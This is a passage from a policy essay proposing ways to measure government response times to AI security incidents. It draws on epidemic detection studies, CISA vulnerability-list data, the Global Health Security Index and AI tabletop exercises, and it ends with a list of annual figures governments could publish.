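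By the same standard, the Medicare case failed on detection (54 days) and notification (29 days) but passed on response, because officials closed the portal within six days of the email. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI and Services Australia, since an outbreak sends sick people to doctors, while an intruder who only reads files may leave only a log entry.

Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) studied outbreaks that the World Health Organization had verified between 1996 and 2009, and found that the median time from an outbreak's start to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14. Over that period, governments invested in surveillance and agreed to stricter international reporting rules, but the internet also spread, which let doctors and journalists pass on rumours much faster. The data can't separate the effects of these changes. A similar improvement in AI response times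 would be just as hard to attribute, because developers are improving their own monitoring while governments hire.

UNICEF and the World Food Programme (2015) studied 49 investments in disaster preparedness in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan. The investments included stockpiles, training and contracts with suppliers, and cost $5.6 million. The study estimated that they would save $12 million in later responses and speed up those responses by two to 50 days, with an average of more than a week. These figures came from a model that compared the expected cost of a response with and without each investment, rather than from observing both cases. The agencies were also assessing the kind of work they do themselves.

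The return also depends on how likely an emergency is. An investment that costs $5.6 million and saves $12 million in an emergency at least breaks even, counting money alone, if the chance of an emergency during its lifetime is 47 per cent or higher. A country with frequent floods is likely to meet that threshold. Someone who doubts that AI emergencies will happen has no reason to expect the same return from preparing for them. They might expect it from contracts and contact lists that are also useful in ordinary cyberattacks, which happen at least as regularly as floods.

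Cybersecurity is the closest comparison. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the recent ones, usually within two weeks. For a 2024 study, Bitsight, a security ratings company, scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations. Half of the listed flaws it tracked were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for flaws not on the list.

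The whole 447-day difference can't be attributed to the list, because CISA lists flaws that criminals are already exploiting, which gives owners a reason to hurry whether or not they have seen the list. CISA's figures from 2023 show a much smaller gap among federal agencies, which fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average, or 36 days faster if the flaw was exposed to the internet. However, the two studies covered different organisations, and one used medians while the other used means. Bitsight also found that federal agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. This is consistent with a binding order working better than a published list, though federal agencies differ from private companies in other ways. A stronger study would track how quickly the same organisations fixed a flaw before and after CISA listed it, and compare that with a flaw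 that criminals had also begun to exploit but CISA hadn't yet listed.

Even with the list, half of the flaws were still unfixed after nearly six months. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said in November 2026 that the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His figure may not hold for most flaws. But if exploitation takes days and repair takes months, the last of the five stages is the slow one, and a testing unit that warns hospitals a week earlier won't protect those that can't install the update. A government that wants to respond faster to AI-driven hacking may get more from paying for engineers in hospitals than from another team of model testers.

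Measuring capacity instead of performance can mislead, as the Global Health Security Index showed. In October 2019 its researchers scored 195 countries on epidemic preparedness and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had high death rates from COVID-19, and several early studies found that countries with higher scores had done no better, or had done worse. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that governments failed to record as COVID-19, and adjusted for the age of each population. They found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates on the whole, though the United States was still a striking exception. Some of them had helped to create the index, but their adjustments were reasonable, and the early studies had mostly left them out. A score for AI capacity might likewise fail to predict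 how a particular government performs, and a crude measure of outcomes might make the score look less accurate than it is.

### AI emergency exercises

Governments have run a few exercises on AI emergencies. In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour discussion of a simulated AI security incident. A second exercise in San Francisco that autumn had about 150 participants and focused on financial services. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook, based on both exercises, for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents.

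Those exercises produced a playbook, which is a form of capacity. CISA didn't publish how long participants took at each stage, and it had no group working without the playbook, so we can't tell from the exercises how much time the playbook saves. Repeating one of the scenarios with new participants who had the playbook would have given at least a rough idea.

Other exercises focus on strategy. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game from researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, players take the parts of governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games, mostly about how competition pushes players to take risks. Officials can learn from such a game what might happen between companies and states, but it won't expose practical causes of delay, such as a security inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

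British ministers told businesses in April 2026 to rehearse their response to a major incident, and the Five Eyes agencies gave similar advice in June. Governments could follow this advice too. The Medicare emails would make a good scenario, because the sequence of events is now public and governments could compare a new team's response times with the real ones.

### What a government could publish

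A small set of figures, updated every year, would let both advocates and skeptics check whether the money is buying speed:

- **Time in each stage.** The median and the slowest tenth for each of the five stages and for the whole response, with the number of incidents. The total needs its own line, because the medians of the stages don't add up to it.
- **Who noticed first.** The share of incidents that the developer, the victim, officials and outsiders each detected.
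- **Time to test.** Days from the announcement of each leading model to the start of an official test, and to the first advice for defenders. When officials had to wait for access, the days before and after the developer's agreement should appear separately.
- **Time to a qualified reader.** Hours from the arrival of a serious report until someone able to judge it replies, including at nights and weekends.
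- **Repairs.** The share of warned organisations that had fixed the problem after 14 days.
- **Drills.** The same times from at least one unannounced exercise a year, so that a quiet year still produces evidence.

Most of these dates are already in officials' emails, so collecting them should take little work. Officials could make their figures look better by classifying awkward incidents as minor and leaving them out. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, so a report limited to high-impact incidents would have omitted it. An auditor should check a sample of the excluded cases each year.
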